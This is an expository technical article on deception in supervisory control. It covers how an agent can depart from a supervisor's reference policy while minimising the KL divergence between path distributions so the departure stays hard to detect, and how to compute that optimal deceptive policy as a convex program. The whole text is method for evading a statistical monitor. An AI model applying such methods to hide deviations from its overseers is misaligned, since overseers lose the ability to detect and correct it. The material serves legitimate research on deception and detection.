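# Deceptive policies under a supervisor's reference policy: Kullback–Leibler divergence, detection error and trade-offs

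## The supervisor, the agent and the reference policy

Deception in supervisory control is a problem in control theory and statistics. A supervisor gives an agent a rule for choosing actions and watches whether the agent follows it. The agent has its own task, which the rule serves badly or not at all, so it departs from the rule, but only as far as the task requires and in ways the supervisor will find hard to distinguish from obedience. The problem is to determine how the agent should depart from the rule, how likely the supervisor is to notice, and what rule the supervisor should give. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2021) formulated the problem this way in *Deception in Supervisory Control*.

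The agent need not be malicious. In one example, the states are intersections on a street map of north-eastern San Francisco and the actions are roads. The reference policy is the behaviour of an average driver, fitted to traffic data. The agent is a patrol that should pass the intersection with the most recorded crime while looking like ordinary traffic. An average driver reaches that intersection with probability 0.28, and the patrol has to reach it with probability at least 0.9.

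### The model

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state and transition probabilities. For each action a available in state s, P(s, a, q) is the probability that the next state is q when the agent takes a in s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached s.

A robot on a grid is the usual illustration. The cells are the states, and the actions are up, down, left and right. In the 20-by-20 grid that Karabag and colleagues use, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. Otherwise the robot slips in one of the three other directions, with probability 0.1 each. (At the edge of the grid, the probability of an impossible direction goes to the remaining ones.)

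A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and can involve chance, as in "go right with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2". A stationary policy depends only on the current state. For example, "in this cell, go right" is stationary, but "go right on the first visit and down on the second" is not. The reference policy, S, is the one the supervisor gives the agent. The deceptive policy, A, is the one the agent follows instead. Karabag and colleagues assume that the reference policy is stationary, because otherwise the calculation would have to treat each state at each time step separately and would soon become too large. This assumption barely limits the supervisor, since stationary policies are enough to reach absorbing targets with the highest possible probability.

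Under a stationary policy, the robot moves as a Markov chain. The probability of going from s to q is the average of P(s, a, q) over the actions a, weighted by the probability that the policy picks a in s. A path is the resulting infinite sequence of states, without the actions. The path distribution is the probability distribution over these sequences under a given policy. For example, if a policy prescribes "right" in the first two cells and neither lies at the edge, the robot's path begins with two steps to the right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

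The occupation measure of an action in a state is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state over a whole path. Suppose a robot pushes a sticking door until it opens, then goes through and never comes back. If each push opens the door with probability one half, the robot pushes twice on average, so the occupation measure of "push" in the state "before the door" is 2.

Both the supervisor and the agent have reachability tasks, which a path fulfils if it enters a given set of target states at any time. The supervisor can set several of these tasks, each with a minimum probability of success. The agent has one target of its own and must reach it with a probability of at least ν, the task threshold. The model assumes that all target states are absorbing, meaning that the agent stays there whatever it does, so entering a target settles whether the task has succeeded.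 A task with several stages, such as fetching a parcel and then delivering it, still fits the model if each state also records how much of the task is complete.

### Why chance gives the agent cover

The supervisor and the agent both know the MDP, and the agent knows the reference policy. The supervisor sees the agent move from state to state but does not see its actions, which makes deception possible.

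If a robot in the middle of the grid is ordered to go right but moves down, the supervisor cannot tell whether it chose "down" or chose "right" and slipped. A robot that chose "right" moves down with probability 0.1, and one that chose "down" does so with probability 0.7. The move is therefore seven times as likely if the robot disobeyed, which is evidence of disobedience but not proof. Three such moves in a row are 343 times as likely if the robot chose "down" each time than if it chose "right" each time.

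If actions never went astray and the reference policy were deterministic, the agent would have no such excuse, because the first move to an unexpected cell would have probability zero under the reference policy and would prove a deviation. Randomness in the reference policy can also hide deviations. If the supervisor has told the agent to toss a coin between two roads, the agent can take whichever it prefers on a given day without revealing a deviation, even if its actions never go astray.

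Karabag and colleagues computed the best deceptive policy for a robot that sometimes slips as it moves through a large grid. The supervisor wants the robot to reach certain green cells, and the reference policy leads to a red cell with a probability of only 0.0001. The agent must reach the red cell with probability 0.3. Its best policy is to steer left during the first steps, when leftward moves could still pass for slips. Near the left border, the reference policy itself prescribes "down", the direction the agent wants to go, so the agent can follow it for a long stretch. It deviates again only when it is close to the red cell. If it happens to end up near the green cells instead, it gives up on its own task, since a deviation there would stand out too much. However, the reference policy in this example follows an almost fixed route, and Karabag and colleagues acknowledge that even this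 agent is easy to detect.

### A four-state example

A much smaller MDP from the same paper allows exact calculation by hand. It has an initial state s0 and three absorbing states, s1, s2 and s3. The agent makes a single choice, in s0, between actions α, β and γ. Action β leads to s1, s2 and s3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, respectively.

| Action in s0 | Probability of ending in s1 or s2 | Probability of ending in s3 |
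|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0 |
| β | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| γ | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the reference policy is "always β", and the agent's target is s3 with a task threshold of 0.2. If the agent follows the reference policy, it reaches s3 with probability 0.1, which is below the threshold. Always choosing γ exceeds the threshold but risks detection. A single run ending in s3 is unremarkable, but the probability of ten runs all ending there is one in ten billion under the reference policy.

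The agent can do better by choosing γ with probability 1/9 and β otherwise. It then ends in s3 with probability 1/9 + (8/9 × 0.1) = 0.2, exactly what its task requires. Over ten runs, the supervisor would see s3 twice on average, compared with once if the agent obeyed, and a difference of that size often arises by chance.

### False alarms and missed detections

A supervisor can make two kinds of error when judging whether the agent followed the reference policy. In a false alarm, the supervisor decides that the agent deviated when it followed the policy, and in a missed detection, the supervisor decides that the agent followed the policy when it deviated. A supervisor can always avoid one kind of error by ignoring the other. For example, a supervisor who never raises the alarm has no false alarms but misses every deviation.

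The standard test for deciding whether the agent deviated is the likelihood-ratio test. The supervisor computes the log-probability of the observed paths under the deceptive policy and subtracts their log-probability under the reference policy. If the difference is at least a constant c, the supervisor decides that the agent deviated. Raising c reduces false alarms and increases missed detections. Among all tests with the same probability of a false alarm, this one has the lowest probability of a missed detection.

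In the four-state example, suppose the supervisor sees one run and raises the alarm if it ends in s3. This is a likelihood-ratio test, because s3 is the only outcome that either deceptive policy makes more probable than the reference policy does. The probability of a false alarm is 0.1. Against an agent that always chooses γ, the probability of a missed detection is zero. Against the agent that mixes, it is 0.8, so the two error probabilities add up to 0.9, only slightly less than the 1 that the supervisor would get by never raising the alarm.

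To run the test, the supervisor needs to know which deceptive policy to compare with the reference policy. A real supervisor will often have only a suspicion, so an agent that plans against this test is assuming a well-informed supervisor. Karabag and colleagues have the agent minimise the average logarithmic difference, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two path distributions.

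### Where the formulation comes from

The term "supervisor" comes from the theory of discrete-event systems, which stay in one state until an event moves them abruptly to another. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give the example of a machine that is idle, working or down. Their earlier paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), showed how to construct a supervisor for such a system. The supervisor observes events as they occur and disables some of the possible next ones, ideally as few as possible, to keep the system within its specification. It can stop a job from starting, for example, but it cannot prevent a breakdown.

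Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the name "supervisor" was meant to distinguish it from a "controller", which by convention forces events to happen. They also recall that computer scientists found the theory trivial, and that an anonymous reviewer from control engineering said finite automata "have no place" in the field. The 1987 paper appeared in the third journal that considered it.

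In this classical theory, disobedience is impossible because an event that the supervisor disables does not occur. In a later, probabilistic branch, the supervisor disables events at random with chosen probabilities, which determines how likely each sequence of events is. Karabag and colleagues keep this setup, except that the supervisor only supplies the probabilities and the agent disables the events. The agent can therefore use different probabilities from the ones it received.

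Karabag, Ornik and Topcu had presented the problem at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in December 2019. That paper, *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, stated the tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the robot eventually reaches a, and after that b". Their 2021 journal version replaced these formulas with reachability tasks, supplied the proofs and added a result on how hard it is to compute the best reference policy.

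Later work has mostly relaxed the model's assumptions about the environment or the observer. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2023), in *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception*, studied deception under partial observation. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) extends the problem to systems whose state varies continuously. Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, considered a supervisor who observes the agent only intermittently. The agent estimates how much evidence of deviation the supervisor would get by looking at that moment, and keeps closer to the reference policy when the estimate is high. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested the method on real boats and drones.

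### Deception about goals

Much of the control literature instead uses "deception" to mean leading an observer to a false belief about one's goal. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, illustrate it with robbers heading for one of three banks. The police know the three banks and try to infer the target from the robbers' movements. If they guess correctly, they set a trap, so the robbers' gain depends on what the police believe when the robbers arrive. Ornik and Topcu call this a belief-induced reward. The robbers do best to set out towards a different bank and turn late, when the police have little time to change their minds.

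In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021), an observer assigns a probability to each possible goal and revises it as the agent moves. The agent can exaggerate, by moving as if towards a decoy, or be ambiguous, by keeping all the goals about equally probable for as long as possible.

Neither manoeuvre would help an agent under a reference policy. The supervisor has a definite expectation of how the agent will move, so a detour towards the wrong bank would itself be a deviation. The agent needs to appear to move as expected. Expected randomness also has different effects in the two settings. In the model of Savas and colleagues, an observer who expects aimless movement learns nothing from the agent's path and considers all goals equally likely throughout. The agent cannot mislead such an observer and might as well take the shortest route. Under a reference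 policy, a supervisor who expects erratic movement gives the agent more room to deviate unnoticed.

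## Measuring deviation by the divergence between path distributions

The KL divergence, which the agent minimises in the model of Karabag and colleagues, compares the probabilities of each outcome under two distributions.

### Definition

For two distributions Q1 and Q2 over the same outcomes x, the KL divergence of Q1 from Q2 is

KL(Q1||Q2) = Σ Q1(x) ln( Q1(x) / Q2(x) ), summed over all x.

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability under Q1 to the probability under Q2, weighted by the probability under Q1. An outcome that never occurs under Q1 contributes nothing. An outcome that can occur under Q1 but never under Q2 makes the sum infinite. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum cannot, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts nats to bits.

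In the four-state example, the final state fully describes a path, and the reference policy "always β" gives s1, s2 and s3 the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the agent always plays γ, only the term for s3 remains:

KL(A||S) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

The agent that plays γ with probability 1/9 (about 0.11) and β otherwise doubles the probability of s3 to 0.2 and multiplies the probabilities of s1 and s2 by 8/9. Its path divergence is

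KL(A||S) = 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044,

about a fiftieth of the price of always playing γ. The agent could also reach s3 with probability 0.2 by playing γ with probability 0.2 and α otherwise. But α always leads to the same state, so one of s1 and s2 would never occur, and the divergence would be at least 0.139. The cheap policy keeps s1 and s2 in their usual proportion of one to eight.

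Exchanging the two distributions generally changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands heads. If the supervisor expects the fair coin and the agent uses the always-heads coin, the divergence is ln 2 nats, or one bit, per toss. A longer run of heads is stronger evidence of deviation but never proves it. If the supervisor expects only heads and the agent tosses a fair coin, the divergence is infinite, and the first tail proves the deviation. In the four-state example, the reverse divergence, KL(S||A), is infinite for the agent that always plays γ and about 0.037 for the agent that mixes.

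### From whole paths to single steps

A large MDP has too many paths to compare one by one. The chain rule makes it possible to compare the next-state distributions in each state instead.

Let P_A(s, q) and P_S(s, q) be the probabilities of moving from s to q under the deceptive and the reference policy, both stationary. The probability of a path s0, s1, …, sk is the product of its transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the ratio of two such products into a sum:

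ln( Pr_A(path) / Pr_S(path) ) = Σ ln( P_A(s_t, s_{t+1}) / P_S(s_t, s_{t+1}) ), summed over t = 0, …, k−1.

The divergence over k steps is the average of this sum when the agent follows A. Each time the agent is in state s, the next term has the average value

d(s) = Σ P_A(s, q) ln( P_A(s, q) / P_S(s, q) ), summed over q,

which is the KL divergence between the two next-state distributions in s. Adding up over time, and letting k grow without limit, gives

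KL(A||S) = Σ N_A(s) d(s), summed over s,

where N_A(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the deceptive policy, or the sum of the occupation measures of all actions in s. Karabag and colleagues prove this for every case in which the path divergence is finite. It is a special case of a rule that Polyanskiy and Wu prove for any pair of random quantities: the divergence of the pair is the divergence of the first quantity plus the average divergence of the second given the first.

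The divergence weights the deviation in each state by how often the agent visits that state, so a large deviation in a state it rarely visits adds little. The reverse divergence would weight each state by how often an agent that follows the reference policy visits it.

If a robot in the middle of the grid has orders to go right and chooses "down" instead, the probabilities of moving in these two directions, 0.7 and 0.1, are swapped, and the other two stay the same. That single step therefore adds d(s) = 0.7 ln 7 − 0.1 ln 7 = 0.6 ln 7 ≈ 1.17 to the divergence. The optimal policy in the 20-by-20 grid has a path divergence of 2.662, equivalent to about 2.3 such moves per path.

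A robot that chooses "down" with probability one tenth adds about 0.018 to the divergence at that step. Ten such steps add 0.18 in total, compared with 1.17 for one open deviation, although the robot chooses "down" once on average in both cases. When the task allows either approach, many slight deviations add less divergence than a single large one.

### What makes a deviation cheap or expensive

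The formula uses only the probabilities of the next state. If a robot can push a door with its left or right arm, and each arm opens it half the time, the robot can swap arms without increasing the divergence, and the supervisor cannot tell the two actions apart however long it watches.

This depends on the supervisor seeing states but not actions. In the variant that Puthumanaillam and colleagues study, the supervisor sees both whenever it looks, so swapping arms would be visible. If the supervisor always saw the action, choosing "down" after an order to go right would make the divergence infinite.

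With states alone, the path divergence is infinite if the agent has any chance of making a transition that never occurs under the reference policy. If the reference in the four-state example were "always α", which never leads to s3, any policy that sometimes reached s3 would have infinite divergence. To check whether the agent can avoid this, Karabag and colleagues remove from the MDP every action that could produce a transition that never occurs under the reference policy. If the agent can still reach its target with probability ν, some policy achieves the task at finite divergence.

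The divergence can also be infinite when every step is possible under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is to push the sticking door until it opens, and the agent stands still instead. At each step the door stays closed with probability 1 rather than one half, which adds ln 2 to the divergence. If the agent waits forever, the sum grows without bound.

An agent can have an infinite divergence and still almost always go unnoticed, for example if it makes a forbidden transition in one run out of a million. The divergence also depends heavily on whether the obedient agent's probability of reaching a state is tiny or exactly zero. Suppose that the obedient agent reached s3 in one run out of a million, and that the deceptive agent raised this to 0.2 by mixing in γ. The deceptive agent's divergence would be about 2.26, but it would be infinite if the obedient agent never reached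 s3.

The table shows how far randomness in the reference policy or the environment lowers the divergence added by one step when a robot in the middle of the grid always chooses "down".

| Reference policy in this cell | Moves never go astray | Moves go astray with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" | infinite | 1.17 |
| "Right" or "down", with probability 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Karabag and colleagues found the same effect for whole paths. They replaced the almost fixed route in the 20-by-20 grid with a less restrictive reference policy, under which an obedient robot reaches the red cell with probability 0.001 instead of 0.0001. The minimum divergence at which the agent could reach that cell with probability 0.3 fell from 2.662 to 1.462.

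### When the supervisor records less

A supervisor may not keep the whole path. It might note only the final state, or the position at every tenth step. The data-processing inequality says that no such summary can increase the divergence. If T is any function of the path, then

KL(A||S) ≥ KL(T(A)||T(S)),

where T(A) and T(S) are the distributions of the summary under the two policies. This follows from the chain rule: the divergence of the full path equals the divergence of the summary plus the average divergence of the path given the summary, and the second part cannot be negative.

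The coarsest useful summary is whether the agent reached its target. If this happens with probability p under the deceptive policy and q under the reference policy, then

KL(A||S) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

The right-hand side is 0.044 for p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, and it grows if p rises further. Therefore, no policy in the four-state example can do better than playing γ with probability 1/9.

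The divergence equals the lower bound only if the agent's successful paths have the same distribution as those of an obedient agent that happens to succeed, and likewise for unsuccessful paths. In the large grid with the less restrictive reference policy, the bound is 1.462, which matches to three decimal places the optimum that Karabag and colleagues report. With the almost fixed route, the bound is 2.15, below the reported 2.662. On these figures, the robot cannot match the obedient agent's distribution of successful paths with the moves it has. Such a path may need a long series of slips to the left, but a robot that chooses "left" every time still goes astray in three moves out of ten.

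### The argument from coding

Karabag and colleagues give one reason from hypothesis testing and two from information theory for using this measure. One of the information-theoretic reasons is that the divergence measures the information that the reference policy lacks as a description of the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the supervisor stores the paths in a compressed file. An efficient code uses short codewords for common paths and long ones for rare paths, about log2(1/q) bits for a path of probability q. A code designed for the wrong distribution wastes space. Cover and Thomas (2006) note in *Elements of Information Theory* that the average waste is the KL divergence in bits. If the agent always plays γ, each run takes log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits in a code designed for "always β". A code designed for this agent would need no bits, since the outcome never varies. For the agent that mixes, the waste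 is 0.064 bits per run.

This gives the divergence a concrete meaning and fits the idea of plausibility: the reference policy explains the agent's behaviour well if little extra information is necessary. But the divergence does not show that the supervisor would notice anything, because the extra information is measured relative to a code designed for the agent's true policy, and the supervisor does not have that code. The file could even be shorter than expected. If every run ended in s2, the most common outcome under the reference policy, each would take 0.32 bits, compared with an average of 0.92 bits for an obedient agent, although the divergence would still be 0.22.

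### The argument from luck

The other reason comes from Sanov's theorem, which gives the approximate probability that a random sample looks very different from its source. Suppose an obedient agent makes n independent runs and, by luck, reaches the deceptive agent's target in a share ν of them, although the reference policy makes this unlikely. Karabag and colleagues state that the probability of this is approximately exp(−n KL(A*||S)), where A* is the optimal deceptive policy. They add that, if it does happen, the observed paths will most likely be distributed as they are under A*. The optimal deceptive policy therefore produces paths like those of an obedient agent that reached the target this often by luck.

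The approximation captures only the rate at which the probability shrinks as n grows. In the four-state example with n = 100, it gives exp(−4.44) ≈ 0.012 for at least twenty runs ending in s3, while the exact probability is 0.002. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) gives an exact formula with an additional term that accounts for the difference and matters less per run as n grows. For always playing γ, the approximation is exact, and the probability that all n runs end in s3 is exp(−n ln 10), or one in 10 to the power n. This is an instance of an identity in *The concentration game* (2026). Among all distributions confined to a given event, the closest to the original is the original conditioned on that event, and its divergence from the original is minus the logarithm of the event's probability.

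The claim that the paths will look like those of A* depends on the conditional limit theorem. Cover and Thomas prove it for a finite number of outcomes, whereas an MDP can have infinitely many paths. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states a version for much more general spaces. One of its examples requires an average to be at least a given value, which is the form of the agent's task constraint. Even then, the theorem describes any fixed number of runs within a large sample, not the whole sample.

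A more serious gap is that Sanov's theorem covers every path distribution with the required success rate, including those that no policy can produce. The one closest to the obedient agent's distribution reweights that agent's paths so that the successful ones have total probability ν and the unsuccessful ones 1 − ν. Its divergence equals the lower bound from the data-processing inequality. The statement about A* is therefore exact only if the agent can attain that bound, as it can in the four-state example. It cannot in the grid with the almost fixed route, where the probability of lucky success shrinks like exp(−2.15n) rather than exp(−2.66n), and the lucky paths differ from the agent's.

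Karabag and colleagues also tested the idea by simulation, in a random MDP with 21 states and on the San Francisco street map. They compared the policy that minimises the KL divergence with two policies that minimise the difference between occupation measures, measured by the sum of absolute differences (the L1 norm) in one and the root of the summed squares (the L2 norm) in the other. All three policies fulfilled the agent's task with probability 0.9, while the reference policy did so with probability 0.30 in the random MDP and 0.28 on the street map. For each policy they ran 100 simulations of 100 paths. They also simulated an obedient agent succeeding by luck, by drawing nine tenths of the paths from its successes and the rest from its failures.

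The L1 and L2 policies produced paths that were more probable under the reference policy than the KL policy's paths, but the KL policy's path probabilities were closer to those of the lucky runs. A supervisor who expects some improbable paths in any large sample could find it odd to see only common ones, as with the agent that always ends in s2.

But a supervisor has no reason to assume that the agent was lucky. On the street map, the probability that an obedient driver passes the chosen intersection in at least 90 of 100 runs is below 10⁻³⁷. Even if the patrol's paths look just like those of such a lucky driver, a supervisor who counts the visits would conclude that the patrol is not following the reference policy.

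## Computing the optimal deceptive policy as a convex program

The agent in the model of Karabag and colleagues has to solve this problem:

minimise KL(A||S) over all policies A, subject to Pr_A(the agent reaches its target) ≥ ν.

The agent must search over all policies, including those that depend on the whole history, and there are too many to compare one by one. But the problem reduces to a convex program with one variable for each action in each state. In a convex program, the average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and its objective value is at most the average of theirs. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and standard software finds it reliably.

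If an agent that follows the reference policy reaches the target with probability at least ν, then following that policy is optimal, because the divergence is zero. The rest of this section assumes that this probability is less than ν.

### Checking that the divergence can be finite

The first step is to apply the test described above, which deletes every action that could produce a transition the reference policy rules out. Every state keeps at least one action, because the test never deletes actions that the reference policy uses. A standard linear program then finds the highest probability of reaching the agent's target using the remaining actions.

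If that probability is at least ν, some policy achieves the task at finite divergence, although others, such as waiting at the sticking door forever, do not. The agent can take the best route to its target and, once it has no chance of success on that route, follow the reference policy for the rest of the run. It deviates for a finite number of steps on average, and each of those steps adds a finite amount to the divergence.

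In the four-state example with the reference policy "always β", all three actions remain because β can lead to every final state. With "always α", only α remains.

### States in which the agent should obey

In some states, deviating has no benefit. One group is the agent's own target: once the agent is there, its task is complete.

The other group consists of the states that are recurrent under the reference policy, meaning that an obedient agent that enters one of them keeps returning to it forever. These states form closed sets that an obedient agent never leaves. The deceptive agent must stay in them too, because any chance of leaving would involve a transition that never occurs under the reference policy and would make its divergence infinite. A closed set that is not itself a target state contains no target states, because targets are absorbing and an agent in one could not return to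 the rest of the set. An agent in such a set can no longer complete its task, so it minimizes its divergence by following the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy sends a robot to a closed corridor, where it patrols forever. An agent with a task elsewhere must finish that task before entering the corridor.

Let D be the set of all other states. An obedient agent visits each state in D only a finite number of times. In the 20-by-20 grid, D contains every cell except the green and red ones, because a robot that keeps slipping eventually ends up in one of those. In the four-state example, D contains only s0.

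### Why the agent cannot linger

A program that uses occupation measures as its variables needs them to be finite, and Karabag and colleagues prove that they are finite throughout D under the optimal policy. Their proof considers only how many times the agent visits a given state s. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the distributions of this count under the agent's policy and the reference policy is at most the divergence between their path distributions.

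Let ρ be the probability that an obedient agent in s will return there later. Since the reference policy is stationary, this probability is the same at every visit, so the number of visits, if there are any, has a geometric distribution. Let M be the deceptive agent's average number of visits, and let M' be the average over only those runs in which it visits s at least once. Among all distributions over 1, 2, 3, … with a given mean, the geometric distribution has the highest entropy, and this leads to the bound

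KL(A||S) ≥ M × [ (1/M') ln( (1/M') / (1 − ρ) ) + (1 − 1/M') ln( (1 − 1/M') / ρ ) ].

The bracketed term is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, the first giving "never return" probability 1/M' and the second giving it probability 1 − ρ. As M grows, this term approaches ln(1/ρ), so the bound grows in proportion to the number of visits. A policy with finite divergence can therefore visit s only a finite number of times on average.

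The sticking door has ρ = 0.5, and an obedient robot spends an average of two steps there. The table gives the minimum divergence for a robot that spends longer there.

| Average number of steps before the door | Least divergence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 63.7 |

A robot can attain these values by pushing only some of the time. If it pushes with probability one half at each step, the door opens with probability one quarter per step, and the robot spends four steps there on average, at a divergence of 0.52.

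### Why a stationary policy is enough

Karabag and colleagues show that the agent gains nothing by remembering its past, for example by deviating only on its third visit to a cell. They construct a second MDP with the same states, in which each action is a lottery over the original actions, such as "right with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2". The cost of a lottery in state s is the KL divergence of its next-state distribution from the reference policy's. By the chain rule, the expected total cost of a run is the path divergence. The agent's problem is therefore to minimise an expected cost while reaching a target with a given probability.

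Both the cost and the probability of success depend only on how often the agent uses each lottery in each state. For any policy with finite occupation measures, a stationary policy that uses the lotteries in each state in the same overall proportions has the same occupation measures, and therefore the same cost and probability of success.

This stationary policy may choose at random between several lotteries in one state. The agent can replace them with a single lottery that gives each original action its average probability. The next-state distribution stays the same, and the expected KL divergence does not rise because the KL divergence is convex. The result is an ordinary stationary policy for the original MDP.

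Randomizing can reduce the divergence substantially. Suppose a robot in the middle of the grid has orders to go right, but is to choose "down" on half of its visits to a cell. If it goes down on every second visit, the supervisor can see the pattern in the record, and the average divergence per visit is 0.58. Tossing a coin on each visit lowers the average to 0.33.

The step from arbitrary to stationary policies comes from the theory of MDPs with constraints on expected costs. *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* establishes it for non-negative costs and very general action sets, which can include a continuum of lotteries. Policies that accumulate visits forever are a known difficulty in this theory. Piunovskiy and Zhang, in *Extreme Occupation Measures in Markov Decision Processes with an Absorbing State*, assume that such policies are not optimal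 in their constrained problem. Karabag and colleagues can prove this for the deception problem, because long stays in D make the objective large.

### The program

The variables are the occupation measures x(s, a) for the states s in D and the actions a available there. Two sums shorten the notation:

N(s) = Σ x(s, a), summed over a, is the expected number of visits to s, and

F(s, q) = Σ x(s, a) P(s, a, q), summed over a, is the expected number of moves from s to q.

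The deceptive agent's probability of moving from s to q is then F(s, q)/N(s). Inserting this into the formula for the path divergence gives the program:

minimise Σ F(s, q) ln( F(s, q) / (N(s) P_S(s, q)) ), summed over s in D and all q,

subject to

1. x(s, a) ≥ 0 for all s in D and all actions a;
2. N(s) = Σ F(r, s), summed over r in D, plus 1 if s is the initial state, for all s in D;
3. Σ F(s, q) ≥ ν, summed over s in D and over q in the agent's target.

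Condition 2 balances the flow: the agent is in s as often as it arrives there, counting the start of the run as an arrival. At the sticking door, a robot that can push or wait satisfies

x(push) + x(wait) = 1 + 0.5 x(push) + x(wait),

so x(push) = 2. However long the robot waits, it needs two pushes on average. The flow condition places no limit on x(wait), but the objective does, because waiting adds to the divergence.

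Condition 3 expresses the task requirement. Because the targets are absorbing, the agent can enter its target only once, so the expected number of entries is the probability of success. If the targets were not absorbing, an agent could meet the condition by entering its target many times in a few runs and never in the others.

The flow condition also allows solutions with an isolated loop, which the agent would circulate in without ever having entered. Such a loop contributes nothing to the task, and it increases the objective being minimized because an obedient agent would eventually leave any loop in D. The optimal solution therefore contains no isolated loops.

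### Why the program is convex

All the conditions are linear in x, so the program is convex if its objective is. The objective is a sum of terms u ln(u/v), where u = F(s, q) and v = N(s) P_S(s, q). The reference policy is fixed, so P_S(s, q) is a constant, and both u and v are linear in x.

The function u ln(u/v) is jointly convex in u and v. This follows from two properties. If both arguments double, the value doubles, and likewise for any other factor. The log-sum inequality provides the other property:

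(u1 + u2) ln( (u1 + u2)/(v1 + v2) ) ≤ u1 ln(u1/v1) + u2 ln(u2/v2).

Together they imply that the function's value at an average of two points is at most the average of its values at those points. Convex functions of linear expressions are convex, as are sums of convex functions, so the objective is convex in x.

The same argument appears in work on making an agent's movements as unpredictable as possible. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the entropy of whole paths, and *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) uses it for the entropy per time step. In both, the objective for each state is the relative entropy between the vector of outgoing flows and a vector with N(s) in every entry.

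Whether the problem is convex depends on the choice of variables. If the agent optimised its action probabilities directly, the divergence would be a sum over states, with each term multiplying the expected number of visits to a state by the divergence of one step there. The number of visits depends on the agent's choices in the other states, so the sum is generally not convex in the action probabilities. Using occupation measures as the variables removes these products. If the supervisor also chooses P_S, the product N(s) P_S(s, q) reappears, and the supervisor's problem is not convex.

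Convexity also implies that an optimal policy succeeds with probability exactly ν, the minimum the task requires. The reference policy's occupation measures give an objective of zero but a success probability below ν. If a solution succeeded with probability above ν, shifting its occupation measures slightly towards those of the reference policy would reduce the divergence and still satisfy the task.

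A minimum exists if at least one policy has finite divergence. Lingering for long makes the divergence large, so one can put a finite upper limit on every variable without excluding the optimum, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded region attains its minimum.

### Solving it and recovering the policy

Many solvers accept convex problems only in a standard form. Karabag and colleagues introduce an additional variable r(s, q) for each possible transition, require that r ≥ u ln(u/v), and minimise the sum of the r(s, q). Rearranged, the requirement is

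u exp(−r/u) ≤ v,

which means that the point (−r, u, v) lies in the exponential cone, a convex set that several solvers handle directly. The objective is now linear, and the cones contain all the curvature. Karabag and colleagues used the modelling package CVX with the solver MOSEK. For the 20-by-20 grid, the program has almost 1,600 occupation measures, four for each cell in D. In general, interior-point methods come arbitrarily close to the optimum of programs like this one in a time that is polynomial in the size of the MDP, as Savas and colleagues note for theirs.

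Normalising x gives the policy. In a state s in D, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a)/N(s). If N(s) = 0, the agent never visits s, so its choice there does not matter. Outside D, it follows the reference policy.

### The four-state example as a program

In the four-state example, the only state in D is s0, and the agent never returns there, so the three occupation measures are simply the probabilities of choosing α, β and γ. Suppose that α leads to s1. (The optimal policy is the same if it leads to s2.) With the reference policy "always β" and ν = 0.2, the program is:

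minimise (xα + 0.1xβ) ln( (xα + 0.1xβ)/0.1 ) + 0.8xβ ln xβ + (0.1xβ + xγ) ln( (0.1xβ + xγ)/0.1 )

subject to xα, xβ, xγ ≥ 0, xα + xβ + xγ = 1 and 0.1xβ + xγ ≥ 0.2.

The three terms correspond to s1, s2 and s3. The task condition holds with equality at the optimum, so xγ = 0.2 − 0.1xβ and xα = 0.8 − 0.9xβ. This leaves one free variable, xβ, which lies between 0 and 8/9.

| xβ | xα | xγ | Divergence |
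|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.044 |

The derivative of the objective with respect to xβ is 0.8 ln( xβ / (8 − 8xβ) ). It is negative for every xβ below 8/9, so the agent should choose β as often as the task allows. This gives the policy described earlier, in which the agent chooses γ with probability 1/9 and β otherwise.

### Tasks with several stages

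For a task with several stages, such as fetching a parcel at a and then delivering it to b, the states also have to record progress. In their conference paper, Karabag and colleagues construct such states for tasks in co-safe linear temporal logic, the part of temporal logic whose formulas a finite path can fulfil. "Eventually reach a, and after that b" is co-safe, but "never enter c" is not, because no finite path can guarantee it.

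Any co-safe formula can be turned into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the path step by step and tracks progress. For the parcel, the automaton has three states: "no parcel", "parcel on board" and "delivered". The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, m) of a robot position s and an automaton state m. Action a leads from (s, m) to (s', m') with probability P(s, a, s') if the automaton moves from m to m' when the robot arrives in s', and with probability zero otherwise.

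The supervisor's task may need its own automaton, in which case the product includes both. If the parcel task is the agent's and the supervisor only wants the robot to reach a certain cell, the agent's automaton has three states and the supervisor's has two. The 400 positions then become at most 400 × 3 × 2 = 2,400 states.

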